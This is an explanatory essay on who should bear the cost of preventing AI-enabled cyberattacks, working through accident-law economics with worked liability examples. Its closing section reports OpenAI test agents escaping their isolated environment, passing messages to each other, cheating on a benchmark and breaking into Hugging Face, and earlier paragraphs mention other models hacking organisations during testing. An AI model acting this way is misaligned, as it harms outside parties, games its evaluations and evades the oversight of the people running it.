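# Who Should Pay to Prevent AI-Enabled Cyber Harm

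## The parties, the attacks and the costs in dispute

AI-enabled cyber harm is the damage from attacks on computer systems in which an AI model does some of the work. The model may write the malicious program, imitate a manager's voice on the telephone or search a company's network for a way in. A person usually gives it the task, though in 2026 several models broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. The damage is the same kind that older cyberattacks caused, such as stolen money, leaked medical records and factories shut down for weeks. Much of it can be prevented, but prevention costs money, and the parties who could prevent the damage are often not the ones who suffer it. People therefore disagree about who should pay.

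### Who can prevent what

In a hypothetical ransomware attack on a company that processes bills for hospitals, a criminal opens an account with an AI service and has its model look for weaknesses in the remote-access software the company runs. The model finds one, writes code to exploit it and helps the criminal get from the first machine to the main database. The criminal copies the patient records, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

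The attacker could have prevented all of the harm at no cost by not attacking. In AI policy, "user" means whoever gives the model its task, so the attacker is also a user. But most users are honest, and some are security staff whose requests look much like a criminal's. Honest users can protect login details from thieves and supervise how the model uses those details.

The developer is the company that trained the model and decided how to release it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Its precautions are called model safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts, check identities and seal off its test environments. It can also restrict its strongest models to vetted customers, which gives defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Only about fifty critical-infrastructure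 organisations had access for the first two months, and about 200 had it later, according to *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

A deployer often sits between the developer and the user. This is a business that builds the developer's model into a product or runs it as an agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a long task by itself. The deployer chooses which tools the agent has, which networks it can reach and whether a human must approve risky steps.

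The software maker, which wrote the remote-access program, can look for flaws before release and issue a repair, or patch, for those found later. The patch protects the targeted organisation, here the billing company, only once that organisation installs it. The organisation also controls who can log in, monitors its own network and keeps the backups that would let it refuse a ransom demand. These are target-side defences. Both parties have to act quickly. Surnow puts the time between a flaw being published and being turned into a weapon at 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.5 days in 2026.

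The remaining parties are the target's customers, the hospitals and their patients. They can do little to stop the attack itself, but a hospital can keep a second billing supplier in reserve and a patient can watch for fraud.

### Three routes to harm

Which of these measures works depends on where the model is running and who started it. In the imagined case, the model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer receives every request and can refuse it, keep a record or close the account. The spies who used Anthropic's model Claude in a 2025 espionage campaign accessed it this way.

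With an open-weight model, by contrast, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training. If a gang downloads such a model, retrains it until it stops refusing and runs it on rented processors, the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The developer's last real chance to take a precaution was before it published the model. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, seems to have had something like this in mind in September 2026, when he told a congressional hearing that the authorities could not punish people for lawfully creating something that a criminal then took, changed and spread (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Associated Press).

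On the third route, an agent attacks without being told to. In the best-known case, reported by Scientific American, OpenAI's agent broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, Meta blamed a misconfiguration for letting a model reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. In these incidents the developer was running its own model on its own tests, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. If a customer's agent did the same thing during ordinary business, those roles would again be split between parties, and the arguments for charging each would differ.

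### Why the attacker seldom pays

On the first two routes, someone meant to do harm, and hardly anyone disputes that this person should pay first. But most cyber attackers are judgment-proof, the lawyers' term for a defendant who cannot pay what a court would award or is beyond the court's reach. Some attackers work for governments. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and a court judgment against them would be worth very little. Others live within reach of the police but could never pay the damages. British police arrested four people in July 2025 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Co-op alone put its costs at £206 million.

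Attackers also destroy far more than they take, a problem that better policing would not solve. In 2024 a gang known as BlackCat crippled Change Healthcare, a company that handles payments for much of American medicine, and its parent, UnitedHealth Group, paid a $22 million ransom. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the affiliate who had given the gang its access then complained of being cheated out of a share. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts UnitedHealth's costs from the attack that year at $3.09 billion. Returning the entire ransom would have covered less than 1% of that.

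The authorities sometimes recover money. In 2025 an FBI team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in the attempted thefts it handled, according to Security Point Break (2026), a security news site. These were financial frauds, where quick action can stop a payment, but freezing funds cannot recover a lost month of production.

On the third route, there may be no criminal to pursue. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that built it. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, saw more room for a case against a company that had tested its agents recklessly. Lawsuits for damages remain possible whether or not there is a criminal case.

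### Two meanings of bearing the cost

Because the attacker is mostly out of reach, the cost falls on parties who were at worst careless. That cost consists of spending on precautions, which make an attack less likely or less severe, and residual loss, the harm that happens anyway.

KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), a study for the UK government, sets out the finer division that the Home Office uses. Costs in anticipation include security software, insurance and compliance work. Costs as a consequence include ransoms and damaged reputation. Costs in response include investigation, repair, compensation and fines. The first group is roughly what precaution means here, although insurance fits badly because a premium mostly moves a loss to someone else. The other two groups make up residual loss.

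One party can pay for precautions while another suffers the loss. A government can order a precaution directly and leave losses with whoever suffers them. Or the law can make a party liable, meaning that it must compensate those harmed, and let it decide which precautions are worth buying. To illustrate liability with invented numbers, suppose better login controls would cost the billing company $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $20 million breach from 5% to 3%. The controls would prevent an average of $400,000 in losses a year, so they are worth buying. But if hospitals and patients suffer three-quarters of any loss, the company itself saves only $100,000 a year on average, and a manager who considers only the company's accounts will reject the controls. If the company must compensate the others, it saves the full $400,000, and the same manager will buy them.

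The same calculation would apply to a developer deciding how closely to monitor its accounts. Liability encourages prevention only if the party can affect the risk, expects a court to hold it liable and has the money to pay. Otherwise it shifts the loss without preventing any harm. The party that pays first also may not bear the full cost. Surnow expects companies to pass some of the cost of attacks to consumers through higher prices and to employees through layoffs.

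Some evidence suggests that organisations respond to losses they expect to bear. IBM (2026) sponsored a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 64% planned to raise security spending after their breach. Of the 456 that answered a follow-up in May 2026, 85% planned to raise it after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. The organisations were reporting plans, and IBM sells security products, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the response than of its size.

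### How large the losses are

Ransoms are usually a small part of the loss from a cyberattack. Surnow lists payments of $4.4 million by the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. A breach with no ransom can cost far more. The credit-reporting company Equifax had $221.5 million in short-term costs, then $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, then at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements, which were precautions paid for after the loss.

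Early estimates of what a big attack will cost tend to be low. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that UnitedHealth expected to lose up to $1.6 billion that year from the Change Healthcare attack. The eventual total was $3.09 billion, made up of $2.2 billion for the response and $867 million for disrupted business. UnitedHealth Group's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results Teleconference Prepared Remarks* (2026) reports a further charge in the last quarter of 2025, which included about $800 million for loans to healthcare providers and other customer balances that the company did not expect to collect.

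The most costly known cyber attack on Britain stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that grades such events, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion, within a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It also counted more than 5,000 other organisations harmed by the attack.

Averages are harder to interpret. IBM puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, nearly twenty times KPMG's figure of £194,729 for a "significant" cyberattack on a British business. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. KPMG included any successful attack that cost at least £500, and most of the businesses in its estimate have fewer than ten employees. It also used a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n losses), which is sensible for describing a typical attack because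 it reduces the effect of a few enormous losses.

KPMG's averages are less suitable for estimating a national total. KPMG multiplied them by about 85,000 affected businesses to get £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of Britain's GDP. By its figures, the 1,229 large businesses attacked in 2024 lost about £875 million in total. The Jaguar Land Rover attack in 2025 alone cost more than twice that, which suggests KPMG's estimate may be too low, though the Jaguar Land Rover figure includes suppliers' losses. KPMG warned that its estimate could instead be too high, since its survey data may overstate how many firms suffer a significant attack and its costs come mainly from American cases. The £14.7 billion is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

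American figures have a different weakness, which is that they mostly measure fraud and leave out many of the costs of ransomware. Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, but fraud made up 85% of that total, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). IC3's own brochure lists $435 million for data breaches, $1.3 billion for breaches of personal data and only $32.3 million for ransomware, about a hundredth of what UnitedHealth alone lost the year before. Security Point Break reports the FBI's explanation that many victims leave downtime and repairs out of their complaints.

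Nobody can say with confidence how much of this is due to AI. In IBM's survey, one malicious breach in four was AI-enabled, mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware, and these breaches cost $6 million on average. The extra million may partly reflect the choice of victim, because financial firms were among the most frequent targets of AI-driven attacks and their breaches are expensive anyway. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reported that the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025 and found 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million. Scams make up a large share of these complaints. The attacks on Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover are not known to have involved AI, but they show how much one intrusion can cost, whatever tools the intruder uses.

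### Who carries the losses now

Of the parties that could have prevented an attack, the targeted organisation now bears most of the loss. It pays for its own recovery, and Surnow notes that it is also the party the law typically holds liable, as data-breach suits show. Software makers and AI developers have so far paid little. SolarWinds escaped liability for a 2020 attack that spread through its software, and Anthropic faced no repercussions for the campaign that used Claude.

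Much of the loss nevertheless falls on people who had no say in the target's security. DW quoted the monitoring centre as saying that most of the Jaguar Land Rover damage was lost output at the company and its suppliers. The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack cost $2.5 billion, says monitoring group* reports that the shutdown threatened to bankrupt some of those suppliers. The £1.9 billion therefore includes other firms' losses, although RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* presents it as the company's own bill. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, so taxpayers pay only if the borrower defaults.

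After the Change Healthcare attack, UnitedHealth lent providers $9.03 billion to keep them going. IBM's *Change Healthcare discloses USD 22M ransomware payment* reported that, despite the loans, 55% of the practice owners in one survey used personal funds to cover bills and payroll. Those owners were in a worse position than UnitedHealth, whose expected loss Fortune called a blip for a company with $372 billion in revenue.

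Most studies of cyber attacks count only the direct costs to the organisation attacked, so they miss losses to anyone else. *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives indicative estimates from research commissioned to fill part of this gap. Data breaches in 2023 led to fraud against an estimated 437,000 people, and fraud of this sort costs about £755 million a year. An attack on a major hospital costs its patients about £11 million. A hypothetical attack that disrupted the railways for a week would cost about £1.8 billion in total. Passengers would lose £281 million through delays, and the wider economy would lose up to £1.4 billion. Network Rail, which runs the tracks and would have to pay for the defences, would lose about £123 million. That is roughly 7% of the total, so a security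 budget based only on Network Rail's own losses would leave out most of the damage.

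## How the economics of accidents divides the cost of prevention

An externality is a loss that falls on someone other than whoever caused it, such as the passengers' share of the cost of a railway shutdown. Economists' standard remedy was long to make whoever causes the harm pay, through damages or a tax. This is hard to apply to AI-enabled attacks because the developer, the software maker and the target could each have prevented the same loss. For cases like this, economists who study accident law look for the arrangement that minimizes the combined cost of precautions and remaining losses, and they treat blame mainly as a means to that end.

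### Bargaining between the parties

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the standard remedy overlooks the harm that prevention itself causes. Smoke from a factory harms the neighbours, but a rule against the smoke harms the factory's owner, so he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, and quiet for the doctor meant fewer sweets for everyone else. Model safeguards involve a similar trade-off, because a model that refused every question about software flaws would hinder security staff as well as criminals.

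Coase's main example has a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land and eat a crop worth $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays that $3 and keeps the steer only if its meat earns him more than all his extra costs. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it. Turning down $3 costs the cattle-raiser as much as paying $3, so he keeps the same herd either way. Similarly, a fence that costs $9 a year is worth having once four steers would do $10 of damage, whichever man is liable. Because the two men can bargain, the law affects how much money each ends up with, but not the size of the herd or whether there is a fence.

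This works only if bargaining is free, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than they would gain from a bargain, they don't make one, and the legal rule then affects how much harm occurs as well as who pays for it.

An AI developer and the eventual victims of its model could hardly bargain, because a billing company does not know which model a criminal will use next year and the developer does not know whom the criminal will attack. Even if one company paid the developer to monitor its accounts more closely, thousands of others would get the same protection for free, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

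Bargaining is easier between parties who already have a contract, such as a developer and a deployer, or a software maker and its customers. But a contract helps only if the customer can judge the risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows this with the example of food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they will avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants will take care without any threat of a lawsuit. But if diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend. A company choosing remote-access software is probably closer to the diner who knows only the average risk. It knows that such programs have flaws but can seldom tell which maker's program has fewer. Shavell found that under those conditions, liability works better than leaving the matter to the market.

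Coase argued that when bargaining fails, the cheapest course is sometimes to put up with the harm, because regulators also cost money and apply general rules to cases the rules do not fit. He thought regulation most likely to help where a harm affects many people, as smoke does. Cyberattacks that spread to suppliers, patients and passengers also affect many people.

### The cheapest cost avoider

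If the parties cannot bargain their way out of a bad rule, it matters a good deal who the law says must bear the loss. Calabresi (1970), in *The Costs of Accidents*, took the goal of accident law to be reducing the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them as far as fairness allows. He proposed placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider. If the loss first fell on an arbitrarily chosen person who could pay anyone else to behave differently, the cheapest cost avoider would be the party most worth paying. This definition uses Coase's bargain as a thought experiment for cases where no real bargain is possible.

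Two years later, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) turned the idea into a test that a court could use. In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of their *Yale Law Journal* article, they proposed that the court ask which party was in the better position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on the comparison. That party bears the loss even if it behaved reasonably. They thought the court should make this judgment instead of calculating whether a precaution was worth its cost, because it is easier and requires knowing only who had better information and more options.

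They tried the test on a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning does little for users because they cannot tell which of them is at risk. The manufacturer can look for a safer product or develop a test that identifies the vulnerable users, so it should normally bear the loss. If it sold such a test with the product, who should bear the loss might change, depending on what else users could buy. A user warned off a cosmetic can choose another brand, but a warning is no use to someone who will die without a medicine. In that case, the manufacturer is still the one who can weigh the lost legs against the cost of more research.

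Misuse does not automatically move the loss to the user. A manufacturer can forbid people to mow near rocks while knowing that they will. An employer who knows that workers are sometimes careless may be better placed than they are to choose equipment that is hard to use carelessly. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot escape the loss simply by forbidding crime in its terms of service. The comparison is weaker for crime, however, because a criminal who meets a refusal will rephrase the request or try another model, while a careless worker does not search for a way around the guard on a machine.

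Calabresi and Hirschoff also recognised that the party best able to weigh the costs is sometimes not the party best able to act, in which case a court has to compare their advantages. This will often happen with AI-enabled attacks. In the hospital-billing case, the developer knows more about what its model can do and how criminals use it, but the billing company knows what its database is worth and can disconnect an exposed machine the same day.

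*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) points out that looking for a single cheapest avoider also assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone by taking some fixed amount of care. If so, only the party that can do it more cheaply should take care. Cyberattacks seldom fit this assumption, because a model's refusal deters some attackers, a patch keeps out some of the rest, and a few get through both.

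### How much care is due

Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule in accident law, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care was enough, rather than who was the cheapest avoider. The best-known formula for deciding this comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

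Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* describes how a barge loaded with flour drifted off and sank in January 1944 after a towing company tried to move it from a New York pier. The employee who was supposed to watch the barge was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L, or B < PL. The most famous formula in negligence law was therefore first used to test whether a victim had taken enough care of its own property.

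PL has to mean the expected loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the total expected loss. Suppose burglaries cost a shop $50,000 a year on average and a $5,000 lock would stop one in fifty of them. The lock would prevent only $1,000 of losses, so it is a bad purchase even though it costs far less than $50,000. A precaution may also prevent many accidents at once. Calabresi and Hirschoff gave the example of a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents, at a cost of $10 each. For the same reason, a developer's monitoring system can be very expensive in total but cheap per target.

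Calabresi and Hirschoff quote Hand's warning, from an earlier case, that the formula's elements can hardly be quantified, even in theory. The formula is better understood as a list of things a court should compare.

A different weakness appears when two parties could each have prevented the same accident. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagined a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Judged separately, each party fails Hand's test if it does nothing. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a careless victim recovers nothing, so the injurer can save the $5 and leave the victim to spend $50 or lose the case. The victim then prevents the accident for $45 more than the injurer would have spent. A court can avoid this result only by considering the two parties' precautions together.

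### The joint-care model

The joint-care model does this with a little calculus. Shavell credits its main results to Brown, who proved them in 1973. In the version needed here, x is what the developer spends on safeguards and y is what the target spends on defences. The probability of a successful attack, p(x, y), falls as either party spends more, and L is the loss if the attack succeeds. The best outcome for society is the one that minimises

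x + y + p(x, y)L

If the best amounts, x\* and y\*, are both greater than zero, they satisfy two first-order conditions:

−(∂p/∂x)L = 1

−(∂p/∂y)L = 1

The left side of the first condition is the expected loss that one more dollar of safeguards would prevent. At the best level of spending, that dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss. If it would prevent two dollars, the developer should spend more, and if it would prevent fifty cents, the developer has spent too much. The second condition is the same for the target's defences, and both are Hand's comparison applied one dollar at a time.

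Both x\* and y\* appear in each condition, because the value of another dollar of safeguards depends on how well the target is defended. Working out the proper level of care for a developer therefore requires some view of what targets do, or should do, to protect themselves. The model can also include deployers and software makers by adding their spending to the sum and one more condition for each.

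The simple model has two parties, an injurer and a victim. It assumes that they are strangers, that they are indifferent to risk itself, and that a liable party pays the full loss. In a cyberattack the obvious injurer is the attacker, but attackers are usually judgment-proof, so the example below treats the developer as the injurer.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a successful attack on a target costs $1 million. Safeguards cost the developer $10,000 a year per target, and defences cost the target $30,000. Each party either buys its precaution or does not, so finding the best outcome means comparing the total costs of four combinations.

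| Precautions | Spending | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Safeguards only | $10,000 | 12% | $120,000 | $130,000 |
| Defences only | $30,000 | 8% | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | $40,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $80,000 |

If only one party could act, it should be the target, because defences alone cut the total cost to $110,000, while safeguards alone cut it to $130,000. The target is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though defences cost three times as much as safeguards and prevent less loss per dollar. But it is better for both parties to act. Once the target has its defences, safeguards prevent only half as much loss as they would for an undefended target, but they still cut the expected loss by another $40,000 at a cost of $10,000, for a net saving of $30,000 a year.

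The parties' choices depend on the liability rule. With no liability, the target bears any loss. Defences reduce its costs from $200,000 to $110,000, so it buys them. The developer would gain nothing from safeguards, so it does not buy them.

Under strict liability with no defence for the developer, the developer pays for every loss. It buys safeguards because they reduce its costs from $200,000 to $130,000. The target knows it will be fully compensated, so it has no financial reason to protect itself. The total cost is $130,000, which is higher than it would be with no liability.

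Under a negligence rule, a developer that skips safeguards has to pay for the loss, and one that buys them owes nothing. The developer therefore buys them, since $10,000 is less than an expected bill of at least $80,000. The target, knowing it will bear any remaining loss, buys defences because they reduce its costs from $120,000 to $70,000. The total cost to both is $80,000.

Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence leads to the same total. The target can recover its loss only if it took due care, so it spends $30,000 on defences. The developer must compensate a careful target, so it buys safeguards, which reduce its costs from $80,000 to $50,000.

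| Rule | Developer buys safeguards | Target buys defences | Developer's cost | Target's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Yes | $0 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Strict liability, no defence | Yes | No | $130,000 | $0 | $130,000 |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $10,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 |
| Strict liability with contributory-negligence defence | Yes | Yes | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |

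The two rules that reach $80,000 prevent the same number of attacks, at least in this simple version of the model. They differ only in who bears the $40,000 of residual loss, which falls on developers under strict liability with the defence and on targets under negligence. The model doesn't determine which is fairer, since that depends on whether one thinks developers should pay for the harm that remains after everyone has been careful or targets should insure themselves against it.

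Comparative fault also leads to $80,000. If only one party is careless, that party bears the whole loss, so each has the same reason to take care as under negligence. The parties share the loss only when both are careless, which never happens in the model. Real courts sometimes find both sides careless, and Shavell notes that the rules can lead to different results in models that allow for this.

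If the developer and the target could bargain freely, they would reach the best outcome, a total cost of $80,000, under either no liability or strict liability without a defence. Under no liability, safeguards would save a defended target $40,000, so it would pay the developer between $10,000 and $40,000 to install them. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the target to protect itself. When they cannot bargain, the total cost is $30,000 higher under no liability and $50,000 higher under strict liability.

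The example also assumes that the target suffers the entire loss. Suppose instead that it suffers only a quarter and owes nobody compensation, like the billing company that rejected better login controls. Under negligence, with safeguards already in place, defences would save the company $20,000 a year but cost it $30,000, so it would leave them out and the total would go back up to $130,000. Making the developer liable for negligence would not correct this. The company would also have to be liable to the hospitals and patients, or a regulator would have to require the defences.

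Shavell points out that under every rule that reaches the best result, the court must be able to work out proper care for at least one party, which generally means knowing how p(x, y) behaves. Under negligence, the court needs to know what the developer should have done, while under strict liability with the defence it needs to know what the target should have done and can leave the developer to work out its own precautions. A judge who finds backups and login controls easier to assess than the training of a language model therefore has a practical reason to prefer strict liability with the defence.

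### When attackers can switch models

The first version of the example assumes that safeguards on one developer's model stop attacks, but some attackers may switch to an open-weight model and carry on. How many would do so is an empirical question. Suppose enough switch to make safeguards much less useful. The yearly chance of loss is still 20% with neither precaution and 8% with defences alone, but it is now 18% with safeguards alone and 7.5% with both.

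The total is now $190,000 with safeguards alone, $115,000 with both precautions, and $110,000 with defences alone. The best outcome is now for only the target to take care, rather than both parties. Safeguards still cost $10,000, but when the target has defences they prevent only half a percentage point of risk, or $5,000 a year.

The ranking of the liability rules also changes. No liability now gives the lowest total, $110,000. Strict liability without a defence gives $190,000, because the target again leaves all prevention to a developer who can do very little. Negligence also gives $110,000 if the court recognises that the developer's safeguards are no longer worth their price. If the court still requires them, the developer will buy them to avoid liability, and the total will be $115,000.

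Strict liability with the contributory-negligence defence gives $110,000 even if the court knows nothing about safeguards. The developer doesn't buy safeguards, because safeguards and compensation together would cost it $85,000, while its expected compensation without them is $80,000. It therefore pays for losses it had no worthwhile way of preventing. Liability in this case works as insurance for targets, and anyone who supports it has to defend it as insurance.

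This result holds only if the target is defended. Against an undefended target, the same safeguards reduce the chance of loss from 20% to 18% and prevent $20,000 in expected losses, twice what they cost. A developer usually cannot provide safeguards for only some targets, so it has to consider the mix. On these numbers, safeguards are worth buying if more than a third of targets are undefended and will remain so, even if those targets ought to have defended themselves. A small clinic with no security staff may stay undefended for years, whatever the law requires of it.

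### How much of the risky activity to do

Besides choosing how careful to be, each party chooses how much of the risky activity to do, which economists call its activity level. Shavell's standard example is driving. Even if a driver keeps to the speed limit and watches the road, every extra mile brings some risk to pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver doesn't have to pay for the harm he causes, so he will go for a drive even if the pleasure is worth less to him than the danger is to others.

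Under a negligence rule, drivers drive too much. Strict liability with a contributory-negligence defence makes them take into account the danger their driving creates, but it also fully compensates careful pedestrians for their injuries. Those pedestrians have no financial reason to walk less along dangerous roads, so they walk too much.

Shavell proved that no ordinary liability rule can lead both the injurer and the victim to choose the right activity level. To do so, each would have to bear the whole expected loss from each extra unit of activity. A liability rule only moves money between them, so it cannot make both bear the whole loss. The result covers any rule based on the size of the loss and the care each side took, including every way of splitting the loss between them.

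An AI developer's activity includes how many models it releases and how many people it serves, and a target's activity includes how much data it stores and how many machines it connects to the internet. In the first version of the worked example, an expected loss of $40,000 remains after both sides take care. Suppose a developer could earn $25,000 by expanding its service in a way that exposes one more target. Under negligence, it would pay only $10,000 for safeguards and would go ahead, even though others would bear the $40,000 loss. Now suppose a company could earn $50,000 by putting one more database online. Under strict liability with the defence, it would pay $30,000 for defences and would also go ahead, even though the defences and the remaining loss total $70,000.

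Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that the Hand formula fails as a rule for promoting efficiency. The activity problem is one reason to agree, since a party can pass Hand's test at every step and still do far too much of something that harms other people. Shavell suggests that courts applying negligence could partly offset this by demanding somewhat more care than the simple model recommends, because the extra expense would discourage the activity.

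Courts could not easily judge the activity level directly. A court can say that a driver was going too fast, but it has no good way to decide how many miles he should drive in a year, or how many people should have access to an AI model. Courts have the same problem with anything else they leave out of the standard of care. Shavell's example is a firm's research into safety technology, on which he expects the firm to spend too little under negligence. For AI developers, such research may matter more than the number of users. A court can see whether a company monitored its accounts, but will find it much harder to tell whether the company should have invented a better way to monitor them.

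The choice between the rules depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Shavell used this to explain why the law imposes strict liability on people who use explosives or keep wild animals. Their activity is unusual and dangerous, while their victims are mostly doing ordinary things. Storing patient records on a computer is also ordinary, which supports putting the residual loss on the developer of an unusually dangerous model. But the argument is weaker where the target has real choices, such as whether to keep twenty years of old records online.

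Policies other than liability can give both injurers and victims an incentive to limit harm. Shavell observes that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused while victims bore their own losses, each side would face the full cost. A tax on the injurer's activity combined with ordinary negligence could also work. Both policies separate what one party pays from what the other receives, and both require a government that can estimate the harm.

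### Whose effort security depends on

The joint-care model allows p(x, y) to take almost any form, but the best division of the cost depends heavily on how different people's efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats a system's reliability as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, so they are tempted to free ride, or leave the effort to others. The paper distinguishes three cases, in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the smallest effort or the largest.

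The search for flaws in a shared open-source program comes close to the total-effort case, because an hour of competent testing is worth about the same whoever does it. Without some arrangement to share the work, the companies with the most at stake will do most of the testing, and the others will do less because they benefit anyway. Too little testing happens overall, because the companies doing it count only their own losses. It would be better for whoever can test most cheaply to do the work and for all the users to share the cost.

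In the weakest-link case, the least careful party determines everyone's security. Developers of equally capable models would be in this position if criminals could switch freely between the models. Suppose four developers each spend $10,000 per target on safeguards and a fifth spends nothing. The criminals will use the fifth model, and the other four developers' $40,000 will prevent very little harm. Making those four pay damages would not help, and no developer has much reason to be more careful than the least careful one. A minimum standard for all five might work. But if the weakest model is an open-weight one that people have already downloaded, nobody can bring it up to the standard, as in the second version of the worked example. The money would then do more good if it were spent on the target's own defenses.

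Repairing a flaw in widely used software is closer to the case in which the strongest effort counts, because one good patch is enough for everyone. Suppose ten companies use the same program, and a flaw in it costs each of them an expected $50,000 a year. Repairing it would cost $120,000 and save them $500,000 in total in the first year, but no company would pay for the repair alone. If one of them had $200,000 at stake, it would pay, and the other nine would benefit for free. Calabresi's search for a single cheapest avoider suits this case because one party's effort is enough. The software maker is the natural candidate, since it knows the code and can spread the cost over all its customers.

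Each organisation has to install the patch itself, and where networks are connected, an intruder can enter through whichever organisation is slowest to do so. Charging the software maker for developing the patch does not get it installed, so somebody also has to pay for installation at every organisation on the network.

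## The case for charging AI developers

A developer can sometimes protect thousands of organisations at once by changing one model or sealing one test environment. People who want developers to pay usually start from this advantage. They add that developers know the most about what their models can do, and that developers make money from the risk while strangers suffer the losses. They also argue that charging developers is fair, even if someone else could prevent the harm more cheaply. A company that blasts rock next to a town should pay for the broken windows, because the townspeople never agreed to the blasting and may gain nothing from it.

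These arguments are strongest when an AI agent attacks without being told to, because no criminal or customer shares the blame. The best-documented example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to know what the models could do and choose suitable safeguards before releasing them. An internal research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, did some of it.

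The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have been unsolvable. Agents stuck on these found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and searched for answers. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold some, and they broke in using previously unknown flaws in the platform and login details that its users had exposed publicly. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because a published description of the test indicated that the grader would also check how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

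Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the activity, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, said that an autonomous agent system had attacked the company and that it did not know which model was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about suspicious activity on their own network. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details they had found in their investigation, but Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that this was how OpenAI realised its own agents were the intruder.

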